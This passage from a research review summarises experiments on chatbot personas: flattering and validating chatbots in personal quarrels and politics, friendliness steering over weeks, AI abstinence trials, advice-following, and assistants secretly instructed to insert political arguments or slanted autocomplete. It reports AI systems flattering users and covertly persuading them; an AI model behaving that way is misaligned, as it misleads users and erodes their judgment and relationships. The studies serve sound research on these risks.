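| Ibrahim and colleagues, conflicts | Instructed to affirm users | Neutral chatbot | No increase in blame |
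| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed to validate users | Chat about pets | Attitudes 2.68 points more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | Standard model | Chat about pets | No significant increase in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to ChatGPT | No chatbot | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic than existing models | No chatbot | No significant change in the gap |

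Much of the disagreement comes from what the flattering chatbot is compared with. If Rathje and colleagues had compared their validating chatbot only with the questioning one, they would have found a difference of nearly 5 points in extremity, almost half of it due to the questioning chatbot. Likewise, if Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the tasks without a chatbot, their main finding would have been that extra flattery leaves people 0.18 standard deviations further apart.

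Both comparisons are valid. Comparing a chatbot's advice with no advice, or with a friend's, is useful to someone deciding whether to consult one, and comparing personas is useful to a developer choosing a default. OpenAI's flattering update in April 2025 moved existing ChatGPT users from one version to another, so the comparison between chatbots is more relevant to it. In that comparison, all the main experiments found that more flattery left people surer of themselves or closer to their original leaning than less flattery did.

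The amount of flattery matters too. In the political experiments, the validating chatbot followed instructions that ordinary products don't have, and the standard model had no significant effect. In the live-chat experiment, the flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading models do, and the critical chatbot was the unusual one, so exaggerated flattery can't explain that result.

Another difference is how much information the chatbot has. It can help with a tax bill because the question contains the necessary facts. In a quarrel, it has only the user's side, so it can add little independent information and its approval may matter more. Conlon and Schwardmann did find convergence in moral tasks, but sending money to an anonymous stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister. They acknowledge that flattery could have stronger effects on questions tied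 to people's identities.

Both kinds of result can be true of the same conversation. Suppose two people rate how right they were in a quarrel, and one starts at 3 and the other at 5. A chatbot that reassures them both might move them to 5 and 6. The gap between them has halved, which counts as convergence, but both are now surer that they did nothing wrong, and a measure based only on the gap would miss that harm. Cheng and colleagues' definition of sycophancy covers such reassurance, including telling a user who admits a mistake that they did what was right for them.

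Whether researchers measured choices or attitudes probably matters less, because Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks included some hypothetical judgements and the letters in the quarrel experiments show that the effect went beyond ratings. Money may have played a part, though. Participants who could earn a bonus for a correct answer had a reason to look past the flattery, whereas feeling vindicated in a quarrel is rewarding in itself.

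Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence by proposing that users expect flattery and discount it. Supporting this, convergence was greater among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. But an experiment on warning labels suggests that discounting may fail in personal conflicts. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that the chatbot was not human, and others saw a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. One possible reason is that people who know a chatbot flatters still don't know what a fair listener would have said about their quarrel.

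### Whether people prefer flattery

People prefer flattery to criticism. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Participants in the political experiments also consistently chose the validating chatbots over the disagreeable ones.

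People may prefer flattery even when they notice that they learn less from it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People who talked to a validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again, but those who talked to a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A popular model with its default settings had similar effects to the validating chatbot.

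Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 participants to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with each of three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

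People mostly explained their choice by how the conversation felt. Those who picked the flattering chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Each conversation had only three turns, so the choice reflects first impressions. Also, 45.4% of participants preferred one of the less flattering chatbots, so a single flattering default would not suit a large minority.

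Conlon and Schwardmann found that people didn't want more flattery than they already get. On five-point scales, participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a marginally significant difference. These effects are tiny, and the choice of model made a bigger difference. Participants chose GPT-5.2 again about 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

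Naveed and Fain tested personas on both sides of the default in one experiment, and their results help reconcile the others. Participants gave the following average ratings out of five:

| Rating | Objective persona | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 for the hard sycophantic persona |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 for the baseline persona |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 for the baseline persona |

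The sycophantic personas did not score significantly better than the baseline one. Approval therefore seems to rise as a chatbot goes from critical to as agreeable as usual, and then to level off. The baseline was already quite agreeable. On one test with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, while an impartial model would average about 50%.

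The objective persona was the least popular but the most reliable under pressure. In a separate test without participants, an automated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the hard sycophantic persona with 8.7%. On ordinary knowledge questions, with no user arguing for a wrong answer, all four scored between 53% and 54.5%. A developer looking only at standard knowledge tests and user ratings would therefore see no reason to choose the objective persona.

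The ratings came from discussions of opinion and the accuracy scores from factual questions, so participants didn't knowingly choose falsehoods. The instructions changed both tone and substance, so it's also unclear whether participants disliked the disagreement or the abrupt manner. They might have accepted the same objections from a kinder persona.

More critical feedback didn't always produce better work, either. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails, get comments from one of the personas and revise their drafts. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those with the soft sycophantic one. But the emails improved by similar amounts in all four groups, and their final quality didn't differ significantly. The emails were short complaints about the wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, so there may have been little for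 sharper criticism to improve.

### What this means for competition between developers

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because the harmful behaviour also attracts users. Conlon and Schwardmann see little sign that the market is making sycophancy worse. Both can be right if approval levels off near the present default, because a company would then gain little by adding flattery but lose approval by removing it. Competition would keep sycophancy roughly where it is, which would fit the lack of any clear trend across models since 2024.

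OpenAI's experience in April 2025 doesn't fully match these findings, because users in its A/B test seemed to like the more flattering version. They may have been responding to other improvements in the same update. People may also want more flattery in conversations about their own lives than in paid decision tasks.

People's choice of when to consult a chatbot could limit the harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants most wanted AI advice on complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and wanted it less on moral ones. They didn't seek it out in tasks where it produced less convergence. But the researchers had set the tasks, whereas at home some people turn to a chatbot because a quarrel has upset them.

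A developer might be able to reduce the harm without losing many users. In the political experiments, people enjoyed the validation, while the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. A persona could in principle acknowledge that someone is hurt and still present the other person's side. The quarrel experiments are also somewhat encouraging, since friendly wording did not make people more stubborn. A useful test would compare such a persona with the current default, measuring how people judged their quarrel and whether they used the assistant again.

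Even if users stopped enjoying flattery, companies might still have a reason to provide it. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised and gains nothing from agreement itself. Users don't know how reliable the chatbot is on their topic, but they can check its answers. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, which pushes answers away from what users believe. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making at least some answers sycophantic.

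A homeowner who expects a roof repair to cost $2,000 might accept a chatbot's estimate of $2,200 but call a roofer to check an estimate of $5,000. The homeowner is therefore less likely to catch the chatbot's mistakes when its answer is close to their own guess. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, sycophancy also depends on how reliable the chatbot is on a topic, so it should vary by topic. Jiang and colleagues found large differences between topics, but they didn't test whether users' checking habits were the cause.

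## Experiments on people: the same assistant over several weeks

Measuring the effect of a single conversation can overstate or understate a persona's influence. Someone may feel vindicated when a chatbot approves of their plan to skip their sister's wedding, then hear a different view from their brother the next day. But people return to the same chatbot, and small effects may build up. If each conversation shifts an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations and nothing fades, 100 conversations shift it by one standard deviation. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between conversations, the total never exceeds 0.1. Researchers have to follow the same people for longer to find out which is closer to the truth.

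### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that just over half of people preferred a flattering chatbot to a neutral or challenging one, suspected that flattery competes with friendship because it provides something people usually get from friends. They began with three short experiments. In the first, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support from either an AI or someone close to them. Participants valued care and understanding (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) much more from people, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Here, d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

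Another 391 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattering one scored higher on care (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), the two things people had mainly wanted from each other, but no higher on practical advice. In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in before talking to one of the chatbots. Those who talked to the flattering one expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

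The main trial tested whether such expectations turn into lasting changes. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics, most of which involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, so the trial tested the effect of agreement rather than friendly wording.

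| Outcome | Flattering group compared with neutral group (d) |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close people over the chatbot for advice | 0.19 lower |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (0.01) |
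| Seeing oneself as better than average | No significant difference (0.06) |

The flattered participants still leaned toward asking friends and family, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

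One possible explanation was that flattery about quarrels had turned participants against the people they had quarrelled with. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this after one conversation in a separate experiment on blame, but that experiment can't rule out resentment that builds up slowly. They think people instead judged their friends against a chatbot that understood them without effort. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because they didn't randomly assign how well understood people felt.

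The two main results come from weekly surveys, but the group without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the start and end, so the trial can't show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. The two chatbots also differed more than two versions of a commercial product usually would. One was told to affirm users, while a second processing step removed validating language from the other's answers.

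An effect of 0.2 is small. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the flattered person would be the less satisfied of the two about 56% of the time. With roughly 340 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects can add up when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot. Suppose 10% of people are unhappy with their social lives. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, lowering everyone's by 0.2 standard deviations would raise that share to 14%, or 40 million more people per billion. But few users have four flattering advice conversations a week. Few Claude conversations sought personal guidance, and Anthropic's automated grader found sycophancy in only 9% of those, though the rate was 25% when the topic was relationships. If one user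 in 20 had as much exposure as the trial's participants, the increase would be about 2 million people per billion.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that people with strong social networks were less affected by the flattery in the study's main outcomes, so their friends' honesty doesn't seem to have offered much protection.

### A chatbot that tries to befriend its user

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. It did this through humour, displays of emotion and interest in the user, which are closer to warmth than to sycophancy. The researchers set a Llama model's friendliness at five levels, from cold and formal to intensely sociable, by adjusting its internal activations as it wrote. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions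 for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the friendliness and come to like the cold versions more. They didn't find the friendly versions more helpful overall.

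Attachment grew in the meantime. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those with a friendly version scored 6 points higher on average. The gap widened over the month, though much of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The friendly versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. A one-session test would therefore have overestimated how long people would enjoy the persona and missed the attachment.

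The effects were strongest at a moderate level of friendliness, half the maximum the researchers tested. They estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was somewhat below that level. Making such a model slightly friendlier might therefore increase attachment, but making it much friendlier would put people off.

For every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person showed what Kirk and colleagues call signs of dependency, meaning that the person's sadness at parting rose over the month while their enjoyment fell. These signs aren't a clinical diagnosis. The friendly versions had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

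The two trials had opposite results on whether people feel better understood over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, that feeling grew slightly with both the flattering and the neutral chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it declined with every version, and fastest with the friendly ones. A chatbot that agrees with people may keep its appeal longer than one that is friendly, but the trials also used different models, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed politics instead of their own lives.

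### Using ChatGPT every day for a month

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Each used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and was told to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

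Neither the manner of the conversation nor its assigned topic had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more fared worse, whichever group they were in. Heavy use might have made them lonelier, or they might have used it more because they were lonely. Every group had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did have a comparison group without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

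Measures of loneliness may miss changes in whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used data from the OpenAI and MIT trial to examine whom participants would choose for a conversation about personal issues. Their preferences had shifted from people toward AI, but only when the daily conversations turned personal.

Shi and colleagues also randomly assigned people to spend five minutes talking to an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Many people who prefer a chatbot to a stranger might still go to a friend first.

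In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some participants the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, for others it had information from a questionnaire, and for the rest it had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, about equally in all three groups. In the memory group and the group with no personalisation, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group showed no such decline in comfort with friends or experts. The researchers suggest that using the questionnaire made the chatbot seem more like a machine and therefore a less natural substitute for a person. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the decline might come from answering the same questions twice.

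### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They wanted to separate the effect of using AI from the habits of people who use it heavily. One randomly chosen group stopped for two weeks and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services.

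Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and those participants also met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. General well-being didn't change significantly. The benefit was larger for people who had had an account for longer, but it was unrelated to how much time they had spent on ChatGPT each day. If heavy use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping.

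Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some reported that during the two weeks they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. This suggests that a chatbot can reduce contact between people just by being useful. If so, making its default persona less flattering or friendly would solve only part of the problem.

The evidence has weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar after adjusting for this. The trial recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed those most attached to it.

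### Whether people follow the advice

A persona can influence what people do only if they act on what the chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. The control group's rate suggests that many people counted fairly trivial suggestions as advice they had followed.

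People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. They reported following more than 60% of the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, although few conversations involved the most serious kinds. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the overall rate of reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. A conversation's overall level of sycophancy made no clear difference, but people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. The flattery result is a correlation from an unplanned analysis.

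Following the advice didn't leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, participants who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People already motivated to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

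People's reports of following advice may also exaggerate its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a real donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, yet donations didn't differ between the three groups. People may be more willing to follow a chatbot's suggestion about sleep than to donate money because of one, but the result shows that they can find an adviser convincing without acting on its advice.

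### How everyday use differs

Paid participants keep talking to a chatbot they might otherwise have abandoned. This matters most when a persona's appeal fades, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because some people would have stopped using it outside the study. Assigning people to talk to a chatbot can also understate its appeal to those who seek it out. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the AI's support above a stranger's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI.

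In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Other trials suggest that memory alone changes little over a few weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but had no effect on their health or on how much they liked it. Akbulut and colleagues found some signs that people revealed more to a chatbot with memory and accepted more of its plausible suggestions. But a commercial chatbot may draw on years of conversations, and some models become more sycophantic when they have a profile of the user.

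There is little evidence about what happens after the first month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship with less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not randomly assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to companions more.

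No trial of this kind can capture how effects spread from one person to another, because most of a participant's friends aren't taking part. Suppose two sisters quarrel and each independently has a 50% chance of apologising. The chance that at least one apologises is 75%. If a flattering chatbot lowers one sister's chance to 40%, that figure falls to 70%. If both sisters use the chatbot, it falls to 64%, a drop of 11 points instead of 5. A trial that recruited only one sister would miss the larger drop.

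The opposite is also possible, since friends who compared their conversations might notice that the chatbot had praised them all and start to discount its praise. Researchers could test this by assigning different chatbot personas to whole universities or towns instead of to individuals. A developer could do this most easily, because it already controls which version each user gets.

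## Experiments on people: a political slant in the assistant

If a widely used chatbot leaned toward one side of a political question, it could move millions of people in the same direction. How far it moved them would depend partly on how it presented its case. In open persuasion, a chatbot spends a whole conversation arguing for a position. In covert persuasion, a developer secretly instructs it to include arguments in conversations about other things. A slant can also be unintended, for example if the training data contain more arguments for one side than for the other.

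### How persuasive an openly argumentative chatbot can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much further each persuader moved participants' ratings than a chat about a non-political topic did.

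| Persuader | Shift toward the persuader's side (points) |
|---|---|
| AI (first two studies) | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public | 4.7 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

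AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants felt less understood by this slower AI, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders had made things up.

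*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Hackenburg's group reached a similar conclusion in 2025, finding that factual richness mattered more than the model's size or how much it personalised its arguments. The evidence on personalisation is mixed, though, as another team found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. For a default persona, a habit of giving long, fact-filled answers may matter more than charm. This fits the earlier finding that flattering chatbots made political attitudes more extreme only when they used facts.

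AI also changed what people did with their money. In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

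These figures are closer to the maximum effect than to a typical one, because the researchers paid people to discuss one policy for a median of 14 minutes. Opinions about well-known politicians also seem harder to change. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute chat shifted support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

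### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how a slanted assistant affects people who use it for their own purposes. The researchers chose universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money.

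The researchers built their own assistant, which ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion.** For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income.
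- **No persuasion.** Another 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant.
- **Open persuasion.** The remaining 632 also kept the unmodified assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The model's secret instructions were to add one or two sentences about basic income when the topic fitted, at most once per conversation. For instance, someone who asked whether AI might take their job could get a remark about how a basic income would help.

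Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot. Covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point and open persuasion moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or nearly four times the estimate. The broader measure of attitudes gives better evidence of a small effect, but that result was only just statistically significant.

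### Why the covert arguments did so little

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. An experiment that assigns people a topic guarantees that they receive the message, but everyday use doesn't.

In the covert group, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's assistant. Without these additions, the share of people who never saw a mention would have been higher. Many other political issues would have given the assistant even fewer opportunities to express a slant. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations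 and immigration in 0.3%.

But the rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. For people who received at least one of the intended arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

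They had also had more time to fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14. These people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an earlier pilot with the same assistant also found fading. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with it and, for half of them, secretly instructed it to defend social media's effects on mental health. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, but the difference shrank to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended.

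It is less certain whether the effects of covert arguments would add up over a longer campaign. The third of people whose earlier conversations had the most openings for these arguments received 1.87 on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against a build-up, because if every argument had the same small effect, the groups would be expected to differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for the trial to detect reliably. The weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect.

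A developer could make the arguments longer or more frequent, but more users would probably notice. Even this restrained version raised people's ratings of the assistant's bias by 0.12 points and lowered their willingness to keep using it by 0.14 points, both on five-point scales. They didn't send fewer messages during the trial, though the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. The trial changed only the system prompt, and post-training can make a model more persuasive, so a determined company might achieve more.

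### Slanted writing assistants

The effects are larger when people encounter the slant while working on the topic itself. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant, built on the early model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side.

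People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Convenience explained some of this, since the effect was larger among people who finished quickly. But their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's view, by about 0.2 standard deviations whichever side it took. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few people recognised the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

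Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions that favoured testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list beforehand changed opinions less, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

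The second experiment covered four topics and measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks in advance. According to *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), a press release about the study, the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and felons' voting rights. Opinions moved toward the assistant's side each time. Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted.

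These researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary product with a mild lean would probably have a weaker effect on each piece of writing, but it might affect many more topics.

### Slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans questioned a chatbot freely. One version of GPT-3.5 had instructions to answer as a liberal, another to answer as a conservative, and a third had no political instructions.

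In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These are large changes after about five messages, but the budget was imaginary, and nearly half the participants had asked the chatbot for its opinion.

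The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one wrote more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A user who checked each statement for errors might therefore find nothing wrong.

The other task suggests what an unintended slant might do. Participants learned about obscure policies, such as the Lacey Act, a conservation law from 1900. On policies that liberals tend to support, even the chatbot without political instructions moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The liberal version had no additional effect. But the experiment had no group that learned about the policies some other way, so we can't tell whether the chatbot leaned liberal or people simply liked the policies once they understood them.

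The same problem affects research on commercial products, where users have no neutral version for comparison. Researchers can still measure the slant itself, though this doesn't show how much it influences readers. *IssueBench* (2025) measures it with about 2.5 million prompts, made by combining 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 kinds of writing request.

### Whether warnings help

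In the second autocomplete experiment, warning people that the assistant was biased didn't reduce its influence, whether they saw the warning before or after writing. In Fisher and colleagues' study, about 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and they were influenced about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but only on some measures.

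Telling readers that a text comes from an AI doesn't reduce its influence either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

Warning people that a chatbot was biased against their own party did make it less persuasive in one experiment. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a chatbot that tried to correct it. The warning reduced the correction by 28%. A general notice about bias in AI had significantly less effect.

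Party loyalty may explain the difference. People who saw the strongest partisan warning wrote longer replies and argued more. Someone using autocomplete has no opponent to argue with, and a general notice gives them no particular claim to doubt. But nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning. The warning also made people less willing to accept corrections from a chatbot that had been instructed to be truthful.

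### What one point could mean in a close vote

Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). For a rough comparison with the possible effect of a covert slant, suppose 7 million people vote in a state referendum and the slant moves opinion by 1 percentage point, as in Velez and colleagues' trial.

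| Who the slant affects | Voters who change sides |
|---|---|
| Every voter | 70,000 |
| Only ChatGPT users, at 44% of voters | 30,800 |
| Only ChatGPT users who start on the other side, at half of those | 15,400 |

The 44% is Pew's figure for all US adults, and voters may differ. The last step is necessary because the trial's assistant argued against each person's own view. A slanted product would push everyone the same way, and about half of its users would already agree with it. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 15,400 voters would change it by 30,800 votes, or 0.44 percentage points. That would be enough to reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%. But given the uncertainty in the trial's estimate, the number of voters who switch could be from zero to about 57,000.

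At 21 points per conversation, openly trying to persuade one in 20 of those ChatGPT users would change about as many votes as eight weeks of covert arguments to all of them. But people would have to choose to have that conversation.

The estimate could easily be too high. Most voters have firmer views on candidates than on basic income, and many people use chatbots less than the trial's paid participants did. Opposing campaigns would also keep making their case, and might use the slant as an argument if they discovered it. If the slant ended two months before the vote, its effect might be almost gone by election day.

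Rival chatbots could cancel the effect or add to it, depending on which way they lean. Even opposite slants in two equally popular products might not cancel, because one model may be more persuasive than the other. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that their persuasiveness varied, with Claude models the most persuasive.

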